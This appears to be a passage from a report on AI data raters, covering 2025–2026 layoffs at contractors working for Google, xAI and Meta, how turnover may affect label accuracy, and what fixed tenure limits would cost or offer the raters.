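Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that budgets and contracts often end raters' tenure before any quality rule would. In August 2025, GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor, cut more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises WIRED's September account. GlobalLogic had hired as many as 2,000 "super raters", many with advanced degrees, for a programme that began in 2023. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, joined in 2024 and says the only reason he was given was a "ramp-down" of the project. Many workers linked the cuts to their complaints about pay and conditions. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their own employees.

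In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 people from the team that labels data for its Grok chatbot, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok* puts this at about a third of the 1,500-person team. The company cut mainly generalists and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the team had added about 700 people since February, so nearly half its members may have worked there for seven months or less. Because expertise and tenure changed together, comparing labels from before and after the cuts could not isolate the effect of losing experience.

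Musen, a Mercor project for Meta, had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Mercor ended it on 11 November 2025. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that Mercor soon offered the workers places on another project at $16 an hour, down from $21. A company that rehires experienced raters at lower pay probably won't get a random sample of them, because those with better offers will go elsewhere.

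In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* (2026) reports that Sama's recent work for Meta was in computer vision and data labelling, so this is not a case of lost preference raters, but it shows how little time there may be for a hand-over. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), one worker says that Meta emptied the work queues in February, on the night a Swedish newspaper published an investigation into Meta's smart glasses.

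Google had earlier ended its contract with Appen, a supplier of search raters, and moved the work to other firms, according to Search Engine Land's *Google to cut thousands of search quality rater jobs*. Google said the change would not affect its products, and had been working on the restructuring with its vendors for more than a year.

None of these reports measures what happened to the labels. In the invented example, losing and immediately replacing a third of the raters would cut average accuracy from 81.3% to 78.9%. Replacing all of them would cut it to 74% and remove everyone who could link the new team to the old one. Rapid growth has a similar effect even if nobody leaves. If a workforce triples in a month, as one contractor described to bianet, two-thirds of the raters are new, and average accuracy in the example falls to about 76%.

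A company can prepare for a change of vendor by keeping its own copies of the anchors, rulings and original labels. It can also have a second vendor judge some of the same items every month, and write a month of overlapping work into each contract.

Ordinary departures also matter when choosing a limit, because they determine how many raters reach it. In CWA's 2025 survey of US data workers, the median respondent had been with their current employer for one year, and only 21% had stayed more than three years. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, found that contracts at Indian labelling firms lasted 12 to 18 months on average, though most of the workers they interviewed labelled images for vehicles. Time with an employer can include several projects, so tenure on any one of them is probably shorter. If 10% of raters leave every month, an eight-month limit would affect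 only the 43% of a cohort who are still there at that point.

### What a tenure limit costs raters

A tenure limit ends raters' jobs even when they are doing well. CWA's respondents reported median pay of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $435 a week. At that rate, a rater who reaches an eight-month limit and needs six weeks to find the next project loses about $2,600, roughly 15% of what they would have earned over the whole period without the gap.

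Changing projects also involves unpaid work. In the same survey, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for time spent on qualification tests, and 26% said they weren't paid for training. Confidentiality agreements make it harder to find another job, because raters can't describe their experience in detail. Some respondents had a disability or health problem that ruled out many other jobs, and a tenure limit would be hardest on them. The respondents came through unions, worker networks and social media, so the percentages may not represent all US raters.

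The company's hiring costs include these losses only if it pays for them. In the example with a $4,000 hiring cost and the steeper fall, the best term was 12 months, and adding a month's severance pay of $3,000 lengthens it to 14. If a limit is worthwhile only when raters bear these losses, a company should probably keep its raters.

Tenure limits can also protect raters. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects through Accenture, suggested in the survey report that jobs involving disturbing material should last six months to a year at most, followed by a transfer to other work at equal pay. Only 1% of respondents had a time limit on such work. Under Kirk's proposal, workers would change tasks without losing their jobs, and a company worried about shortcuts could likewise move raters to a different project. It should tell raters the date of the move when they join, pay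 for any new training and tests, and agree with them on a description of the work that they can show to other employers.
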